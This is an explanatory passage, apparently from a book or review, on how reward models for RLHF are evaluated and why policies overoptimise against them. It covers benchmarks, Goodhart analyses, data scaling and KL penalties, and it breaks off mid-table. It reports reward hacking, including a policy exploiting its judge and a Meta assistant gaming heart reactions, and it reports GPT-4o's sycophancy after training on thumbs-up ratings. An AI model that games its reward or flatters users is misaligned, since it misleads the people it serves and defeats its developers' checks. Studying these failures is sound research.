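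Accuracy can fall far more when the responses come from a different source. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's responses, which come from many models, and responses from the 2.8-billion-parameter policy they planned to train. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs of the policy's responses.

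Some of that drop was unavoidable, since two responses from one policy tend to be close in quality. Even the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses reached only 66.0% on such pairs. The remaining seven points of the drop came from training on other models' responses, and testing on more UltraFeedback pairs would not have revealed this loss.

The choice of models used to write the test responses can also bias a comparison between reward models. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they started from, or from closely related models. A test set written by a single model family would therefore inflate the scores of reward models built from that family.

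Best-of-N selection is the test closest to reinforcement learning, because it picks the responses that the reward model scores highest. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses to each question in a set with checkable answers. They then measured how often the response that a reward model scored highest was correct as the number of candidates grew. On one set of programming tasks, many reward models selected correct responses less often as candidates were added, so the test detected overoptimisation without training a policy.

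However, the test covers only mild optimisation. By the formula given earlier, choosing the best of 32 responses moves the distribution by 2.5 nats. Ziegler and colleagues let a policy move 10 nats, and moving that far by choosing the best response would take about 60,000 responses per prompt.

### Moving to another dataset

Testing a reward model on a new dataset changes the prompts, labellers and response models at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured the effect with three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category. The table gives the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the helpfulness datasets' own labels.

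| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so the fair comparison is down each column. The model trained on HelpSteer3 had the highest score of the three on its own held-out pairs, but on Anthropic's pairs it was nearly 12 points less accurate than the model trained on Anthropic's data.

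The study mainly examines weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained on half of each dataset, then labelled the other half by giving each response a probability of being preferred. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained only on those probabilities. Le and colleagues repeated the procedure with a pair of Qwen models.

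On held-out pairs from the source dataset, the large models averaged 1.0 point below the same models trained on the original labels. On the other datasets, they averaged 6.4 points below models trained directly on those datasets. Most of that gap did not come from the weak labels, since large models trained on the source dataset's original labels still fell 5.2 points short.

The datasets differ in several ways that could explain the lost accuracy. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic's. Anthropic's labels come from people choosing between two replies, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings. The study cannot separate these possible causes. Some of the lost accuracy may not be error, because two groups of labellers can disagree about which response is better.

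Le and colleagues partly closed the gap by penalising the large model when its internal representation of a response drifted from the original language model's. For the Llama model trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels, this raised accuracy on Anthropic's pairs from 54% to 61% without lowering it on HelpSteer3. For Qwen, accuracy on the same transfer fell from 59% to 57%.

### How benchmarks are built

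Benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same test pairs. *RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety. Many of its prompts and responses came from existing tests of language models, which developers also use to evaluate finished policies. A reward model could therefore do well on both because it had seen the same material.

*RewardBench 2* was designed to avoid this. It has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased requests that people typed to chatbots, and the team checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common evaluations. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

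The team built each of the six categories differently. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which responses contained errors. For instruction following, the team added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checked the responses. All four responses to such a prompt came from the same model, so a reward model could not use authorship to identify the correct one. Mathematics and safety items were checked by hand. In the "focus" category, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, a method similar to the one NVIDIA used to build pairs for Nemotron-Cascade.

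The sixth category, "ties", contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. If the model strongly favoured one correct answer, such as "red", training might push a policy to give that answer every time.

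Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, comparing responses from 20 language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from one model. The team left out prompts that the model nearly always got right or wrong, since these leave a reward model little to choose between. Reward models often failed to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The best did so in 69% of pairs, and some others in less than 60%.

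### Which scores predicted the finished policy

Frick and colleagues then tested whether any of these measures predicted how much people would like the resulting policy. They chose nine reward models, mostly strong performers on *RewardBench*, and used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they took the response each reward model scored highest as the chosen response and one of random rank as the rejected response, then trained the Llama model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

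The nine policies scored between 1,172 and 1,216 on the site's scale, so the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained Llama model scored 1,178, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over that.

Plain accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one of them. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 language models overall predicted almost nothing. This makes sense because a reward model can rank models correctly by recognising their styles, while training requires it to choose among responses from a single model. *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the votes.

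These conclusions rest on only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many measures before picking the best. The negative result for *RewardBench* is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the reward models had similarly high scores on it. Finally, each reward model judged only responses from the starting policy, so the experiment did not test how well it would score responses from a policy that was learning to exploit it.

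*RewardBench 2* reports a test that included reinforcement learning. The team first used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87. The team then trained the same starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks.

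| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu 3, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tulu 3, trained only on Skywork's prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three weak ones, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

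The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at selecting responses, but they barely improved the policy. Among the nine models in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made almost no difference. The benchmark was therefore useful for flagging weak reward models, but it could not guarantee that a high-scoring one would improve the policy. The team advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's model family instead of downloading the reward model.

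These results may understate the harm that reinforcement learning can do. The team reported each policy at its best point in training, which would hide any later decline. One of the nine reward models in the first row had trained for three epochs at a high learning rate, and its benchmark score was six points lower than after one epoch. Its policy still did about as well as the others, but its best-of-16 result was the worst of the nine.

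Human votes on the finished policy are also an imperfect standard. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* points out that human approval supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the same mistakes can affect both. If labellers prefer fluent falsehoods, voters may well prefer the policy that learned to produce them.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark score means much less if the reward model trained on the benchmark's own prompts. Some prompts in Skywork AI's 2024 preference dataset overlapped with those in *RewardBench*. The company released a second version without about 5,000 affected pairs and retrained its reward models. On the newer benchmark, the original 27-billion-parameter model scores 75.8 and the retrained one 75.3, so the overlapping pairs seem to have made little difference to the model's general quality. These scores do not show how much the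 overlap inflated the original model's score on *RewardBench*.

A developer can fit a reward model to a benchmark without training on its text, by trying many datasets and settings and keeping whichever scores best. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the original RewardBench and on RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the paper's own team had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

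New test data is the best defence against overfitting to a benchmark, but developers can tune their models to it once it is public. Frick and colleagues can refresh the human-preference half of their benchmark with recent votes. A developer can also keep a private test set and use it only for final decisions.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Even a clean test set measures average accuracy over the responses it contains, while training pushes the policy towards the responses that score highest. An error on a rare kind of response, such as the motivational slogans described earlier, barely affects accuracy, but training can make that kind of response common. However strictly the developer limits the average error on the training distribution, an error on a rare enough kind of response can stay within the limit and still ruin the policy.

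Training may never find such a response. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect training over a fixed period. The probability below which this holds falls exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run could do serious damage in a longer one.

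In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a reward model's accuracy is related to the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, and calculated what share of the improvement available from the gold model each proxy's policy achieved. Accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, and proxies of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. The connection could be even weaker for real reward models, which differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as the number.

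This is partly because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair or a poor response to a prompt, each a third of the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Suppose also that two reward models both rank all four kinds of response correctly.

| Reward model | Good | Fair | Poor | Gibberish | Variance over the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
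| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −1 | 0.0003 |

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each response has an adjustable weight. Training changes that weight at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. For the good response, the rate is 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.133 with model A and 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.0067 with model B. B's gaps between likely responses are all one-twentieth the size of A's, so without a KL penalty the policy takes 20 times as long to improve by the same amount. Rescaling the models to the same range would not help, because they already share the same highest and lowest scores, and nearly all of B's range reflects a distinction that the policy does not need.

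Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the variance of the scores falls, the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to that variance raised to the power −1/3. The variance is over the responses the policy is likely to write, so it depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give another policy's responses nearly equal scores. This might help explain why the Llama-based reward models improved the Tulu policy so little, though nobody tested that explanation.

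Razin and colleagues compressed the gold model's scores without changing any rankings, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. It improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Some ordinary proxies beat the uncompressed gold model for the first couple of passes over the prompts, although with longer training their policies stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. After one pass, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the team built specifically to separate variance from accuracy, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

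High variance alone is no better a guide than accuracy alone. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score for every policy. But the model was inaccurate, and the true score did not rise to match.

Some reward model errors can even help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre response worth 0.6 on 30% of attempts, the best response, worth 1, on 1%, and worthless responses otherwise. The average reward is 0.19, so accurate scores reinforce the mediocre response at a rate of 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.123 and the best one at only 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008. The policy can then stay on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored that response near zero would be less accurate but would steer the policy away from it.

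Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust accuracy for how much harm each wrong ranking would do to a particular policy. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

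## Optimising against a reward model trained on limited data

The highest-scoring response among many candidates may be good, or the reward model may overrate it, and a larger pool of candidates contains larger errors. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a language model answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model picks the answer it scores highest. It picked "A sponge" from 10 attempts and an answer about a tornado from 100. The proxy scored the tornado answer higher than "A sponge", but the gold reward model rated it below the language model's average response.

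### Quality plus noise

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among responses that score 3, quality and error each average 1.5 because they have the same distribution. So when the variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real on average.

The same reasoning extends to unequal variances. If quality has variance σ² and the error has variance τ², the most likely quality v behind a score of u is the value that minimises

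v²/σ² + (u − v)²/τ².

This sum is lowest when v/σ² = (u − v)/τ², which gives

v = u × σ² / (σ² + τ²).

With normal distributions, the most likely value is also the average. A reward model trained on fewer comparisons usually makes larger errors, so τ² is larger and a smaller share of the gain in reward is a real gain in quality. The table shows the formula's results for best-of-N sampling, with quality measured in standard deviations.

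| Variance of the error | Best of 16: gain in score | Best of 16: gain in quality | Best of 1,000: gain in score | Best of 1,000: gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Optimising against the noisiest reward model produces the largest predicted gain in response quality but the smallest actual gain. Scaling down its scores by the right factor would make the prediction accurate, but the same responses would still score highest, so their quality would not improve.

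Even in the bottom row, the best of 1,000 is better than the best of 16, because quality rises by a fixed fraction of a point for each extra point of score. A fall in true quality must therefore have another cause.

### Errors that make quality fall

Rare, large errors are one possible cause. Suppose quality is normally distributed as before, and the reward model scores 999 responses in every 1,000 perfectly but overrates the other by 10 points, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average quality of 1.74, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.27. With 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated. An overrated response almost always gets the highest score, so the average quality of the highest-scoring response drops to 1.37.

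Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse what happens as selection for high reward-model scores becomes extreme. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have light tails, as normally distributed errors do, average quality can keep rising without limit. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of large errors falls off more slowly than any exponential, nearly every top score can come from a huge error, and average quality then returns to its level before selection.

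The average quality of responses can't fall below its starting level in this setting. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post from which the paper grew, makes clear that this result depends on the errors being independent of quality. When they are, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score.

Heavy tails do not seem to be the main problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors had light tails too. The researchers think the assumption of independence is more likely to fail.

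If a reward model's errors depend on response quality, selecting for higher scores can lower average quality, even if the errors have light tails and average zero. In an example from the post, the reward model scores responses exactly unless they are within one standard deviation of average quality, in which case their scores have normally distributed errors with variance 4. Responses that score above 1.5 have an average quality of 0.70, while those that score above 3 have an average of 0.34, because about 97% of those scoring above 3 are ordinary responses with large positive errors.

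Real reward models probably make their largest errors on unfamiliar responses instead, which is worse, because training moves the policy towards them.

### The curves measured in 2022

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that optimising a policy against a reward model at first improved its summaries, according to human judges, and then made them worse. With enough optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

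To measure the whole curve, Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the proxy reward models described earlier. They plotted the gold reward model's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The square root of the KL divergence is a natural measure of distance from the starting policy. KL divergence is zero at that policy and cannot be negative, so a small change of size ε raises it in proportion to ε². The same change raises the reward in proportion to ε, so reward should at first grow in proportion to √KL. Bai and colleagues, who give this explanation, found a roughly linear relationship between reward and √KL for much of their training.

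Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each method of optimisation:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is about the distance produced by choosing the best of 1,400 responses. The score falls back to its starting level at d = 5, or 25 nats. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the value of d at which it occurs. In the second formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the logarithm makes the decline beyond it more gradual.

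The researchers chose the first formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted gold scores well for best-of-N with up to 60,000 responses. The second formula can't be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in the gold score.

Optimising against larger proxies produced higher peak gold scores, mainly because β fell smoothly with proxy size. Gao and colleagues interpret this fall as a sign that larger proxies are more robust to unfamiliar responses. Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. However, the team compared only two policy sizes, and both policies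 were far weaker than current models.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same gain in gold score, so a budget of 10 nats is not comparable between the two methods. They looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The researchers also varied the amount of training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. At that threshold, held-out loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for always predicting even odds. With 8,000 comparisons it was 0.655. Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to reach the threshold, but this contradicted other results at OpenAI and may be peculiar to the set-up. Neither α nor β followed a simple rule as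 the dataset grew, so the formulas cannot be used to predict how much a given number of new comparisons would help.

### Checking one reward model against another

A developer without a gold model can still look for overoptimisation by training two reward models on separate data. Bai and colleagues split Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. Because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, they subtracted each model's average score on a common held-out set from its scores.

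The two scores rose together early in training. After the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own responses, the first reward model began to score responses higher than the second did. By then, the policy was exploiting errors specific to one half of the data.

The team repeated the test with reward models and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the other half of the data.

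This test misses any error that both reward models make, and they could share errors because the two halves had the same workers and the same kinds of prompt. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, errors common to both models have a variance of 0.5, and errors particular to each have a variance of 0.5. When selection raises the first model's score by 2 points, the second model's score rises by 1.5 on average, but quality rises by only 1. The test would estimate that a quarter of the gain was false, when the true share was half.

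Bai and colleagues had workers compare policies from different points in a later training run. The reward model's scores considerably overestimated how much people would prefer the trained policies. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy had written single replies to existing dialogues during training, whereas in the workers' tests the competing policies wrote all of the assistant's replies.

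*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's language model for chatting in character on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the first reward model. Engagement is a questionable measure of quality, and this was a single release, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

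Meta's reward models also quickly became less accurate on new comparisons. One trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 correctly ranked 72.5% of pairs from its most recent batch, but only 56% to 58% of pairs from batches collected over the next three months. A policy that changes as often as Meta's did can soon produce responses that an old reward model ranks little better than chance.

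### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the rule for data that the 2022 experiments lacked. The best attainable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from its starting point. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. With little data, letting the policy move further does not help, and with a tight KL budget, neither does collecting more data.

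Their theory assumes a large pool of possible responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has the same probability p of suiting a given prompt. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to quality. The researchers prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data.

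The quality of the starting policy's choices is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Raising the average quality by g, by any method, requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats from the starting policy. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). When σ is 1, a divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 points, and a gain of 4 points requires at least 8 nats.

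M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so its expected quality is the average. No policy can therefore do better than picking the best response that appears in the data and suits the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The best of n independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The policy can also choose a response of average expected quality, which adds one to the count and limits its expected gain over the mean to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

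Both limits hold for every policy, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one. The argument holds however the developer trained the reward model, even if every label is correct.

A well-chosen dataset can bring the gain close to the upper limit. With about M comparisons, labellers can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. This gives a complete ranking, from which a policy can pick the best suitable response. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M is large. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough comparisons.

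By this rule, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the dataset size, adding 0.69 nats each time the data doubles. But the formula describes the best result any policy could achieve, which levels off and never falls. It therefore limits how high the peak can be but does not explain the decline after it.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot comparison site. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch, then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they tried best-of-N with N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

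The researchers then fitted curves to these peaks. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Results were similar when the team replaced best-of-N with a weighting that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. They were also similar with noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, though the curves fitted slightly less closely. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M explained slightly more of the variation than √log M (95.4% against 95.1%). With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √log M over log M for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish between the two formulas for the smallest.

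The experiment gives strong evidence of diminishing returns but only weak evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the curves for √log M and log M have almost the same shape, and if they agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The difference would matter more for a much larger dataset, since another hundredfold increase in data would add 59% of the gain seen across the whole experiment under √log M and 74% under log M.

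Either way, returns diminish quickly. The largest dataset is 500 times the size of the smallest, but √log M rises only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The measured gain may rise by a different percentage because the fitted curves also include a constant. The theoretical limit also depends on p. If 1% of the pool suits each prompt, the limit rises more than 80%, from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

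The design leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The variety of prompts may have helped more than the number of comparisons. The proxies with more data also trained for longer. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data received one update and the proxy with the most received 500. Gao and colleagues found that repeated epochs did not help, which makes longer training a less likely explanation, but it could still matter for a proxy that received a single update.

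The labels came from a model. The researchers did not train any policies and only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed one, so the experiment did not cover the unfamiliar responses that reinforcement learning can produce. The fits describe the peak's height, not the KL divergence at which it occurred, so they do not directly test the advice on setting a KL budget.

The theory's assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic. Responses to similar prompts resemble one another, and a reward model is useful because it can judge responses that nobody compared. Taken literally, the theory would predict almost no gain in the experiment, because the training pairs included none of the test prompts or their responses. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, but they did not measure it. The gold scores were also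 not quite normally distributed for the four prompts they checked. The close fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the theory behind it.

### Reward from users' reactions

Labels from users are far more plentiful than labels from paid annotators, so they might ease the shortage of data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on a million examples to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

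The team then trained three policies with identical rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. In a live test, hearts increased by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, compared with a weight of zero. Helpfulness scores fell, and fell further with the larger weight. With too much optimisation, the policy also repeatedly ended its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. The high correlation had not ruled this out, because none of the ten earlier versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

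OpenAI had a more serious problem with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this could be a safety concern for people's mental health.

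The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

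OpenAI did not publish the weights of the different rewards or the results of training without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much that data contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says made sycophancy worse in some cases. Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that rewarding a model for users' reactions can cause this kind of shift, because they varied only the weight on hearts.

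More data would not necessarily have helped. If users prefer flattering answers, a reward model that perfectly predicted their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still push the policy towards flattery.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release found no general problem, but none of the evaluations used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results from users and released the update.

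## Methods that limit exploitation of the reward model

Once the reward model is trained, a developer can limit the harm from its errors by keeping the policy close to its starting point, combining several reward models, or retraining the reward model as the policy changes. A developer can also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. All of these methods can help, but none has prevented overoptimisation in every setting.

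### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The usual limit is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β).

The same exponential applies to errors in the score. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 1 point. With β = 1, the error multiplies that response's odds against any correctly scored response by e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.2, it multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this result, in which the harm from a given error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

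In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. The gold score was about the same at any given KL divergence, whatever the penalty, and the penalty only made it level off sooner. Because the penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, the team left it out of their other experiments. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

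Proximal policy optimisation already discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues saw signs that this built-in constraint causes less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

If a penalty is equivalent to early stopping, a developer could instead stop training when quality peaks. Finding that peak requires new judgements of the policy's responses, because the proxy score keeps rising after it. Choosing a good value for the penalty coefficient β requires the same kind of judgements.

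A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach arbitrarily high scores with no gain in quality, despite the penalty. Suppose one response in a million is overrated by 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average score but increases the KL divergence by only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in practice.

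Too strong a penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that in an experiment with checkable answers, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper explains that the penalty ties the policy to the starting model's mix of correct answers and exploits, so it undid the improvement that training had been making to that mix.

Reinforcement learning also seems to use its KL budget inefficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate the highest average score that any method could reach at a given divergence. For the best policy, the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one is score/β minus a constant for the prompt. Averaging this over the new policy's responses, averaging it again over the starting policy's, and subtracting gives

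gain in average score = β × (KL of new from old + KL of old from new).

The team estimated this limit from the starting policy's responses alone, for Reddit summaries and for prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-N sampling came close to the limit, but at high divergences this took almost 10,000 responses per prompt. Proximal policy optimisation and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short even after an extensive search for good settings. The scores came from the reward model being optimised, so the experiment did not measure true quality.

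Some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, were trained with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with one that does not hold the policy near its starting point. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the score, where a slight change to the response changes the score a lot but should barely change the response's quality. Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the policy's gradient from the objective, which steers training towards flatter regions.

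In one experiment, researchers trained a policy with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, using a small language model with access to the correct answers as the judge. The gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. In RLHF, a GPT model preferred policies trained with gradient regularisation to those trained with a KL penalty. The researchers also found that periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

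Their theory assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. It also does not rule out flat regions where the reward model is consistently wrong, and a steady preference for longer answers might create such a region.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies its penalty to the reward model's internal representation of responses instead of to token probabilities, which is meant to restrict the policy less.

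### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained separately should make somewhat different mistakes, so a developer can train several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining them: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies each rule to invented scores from five reward models.

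| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
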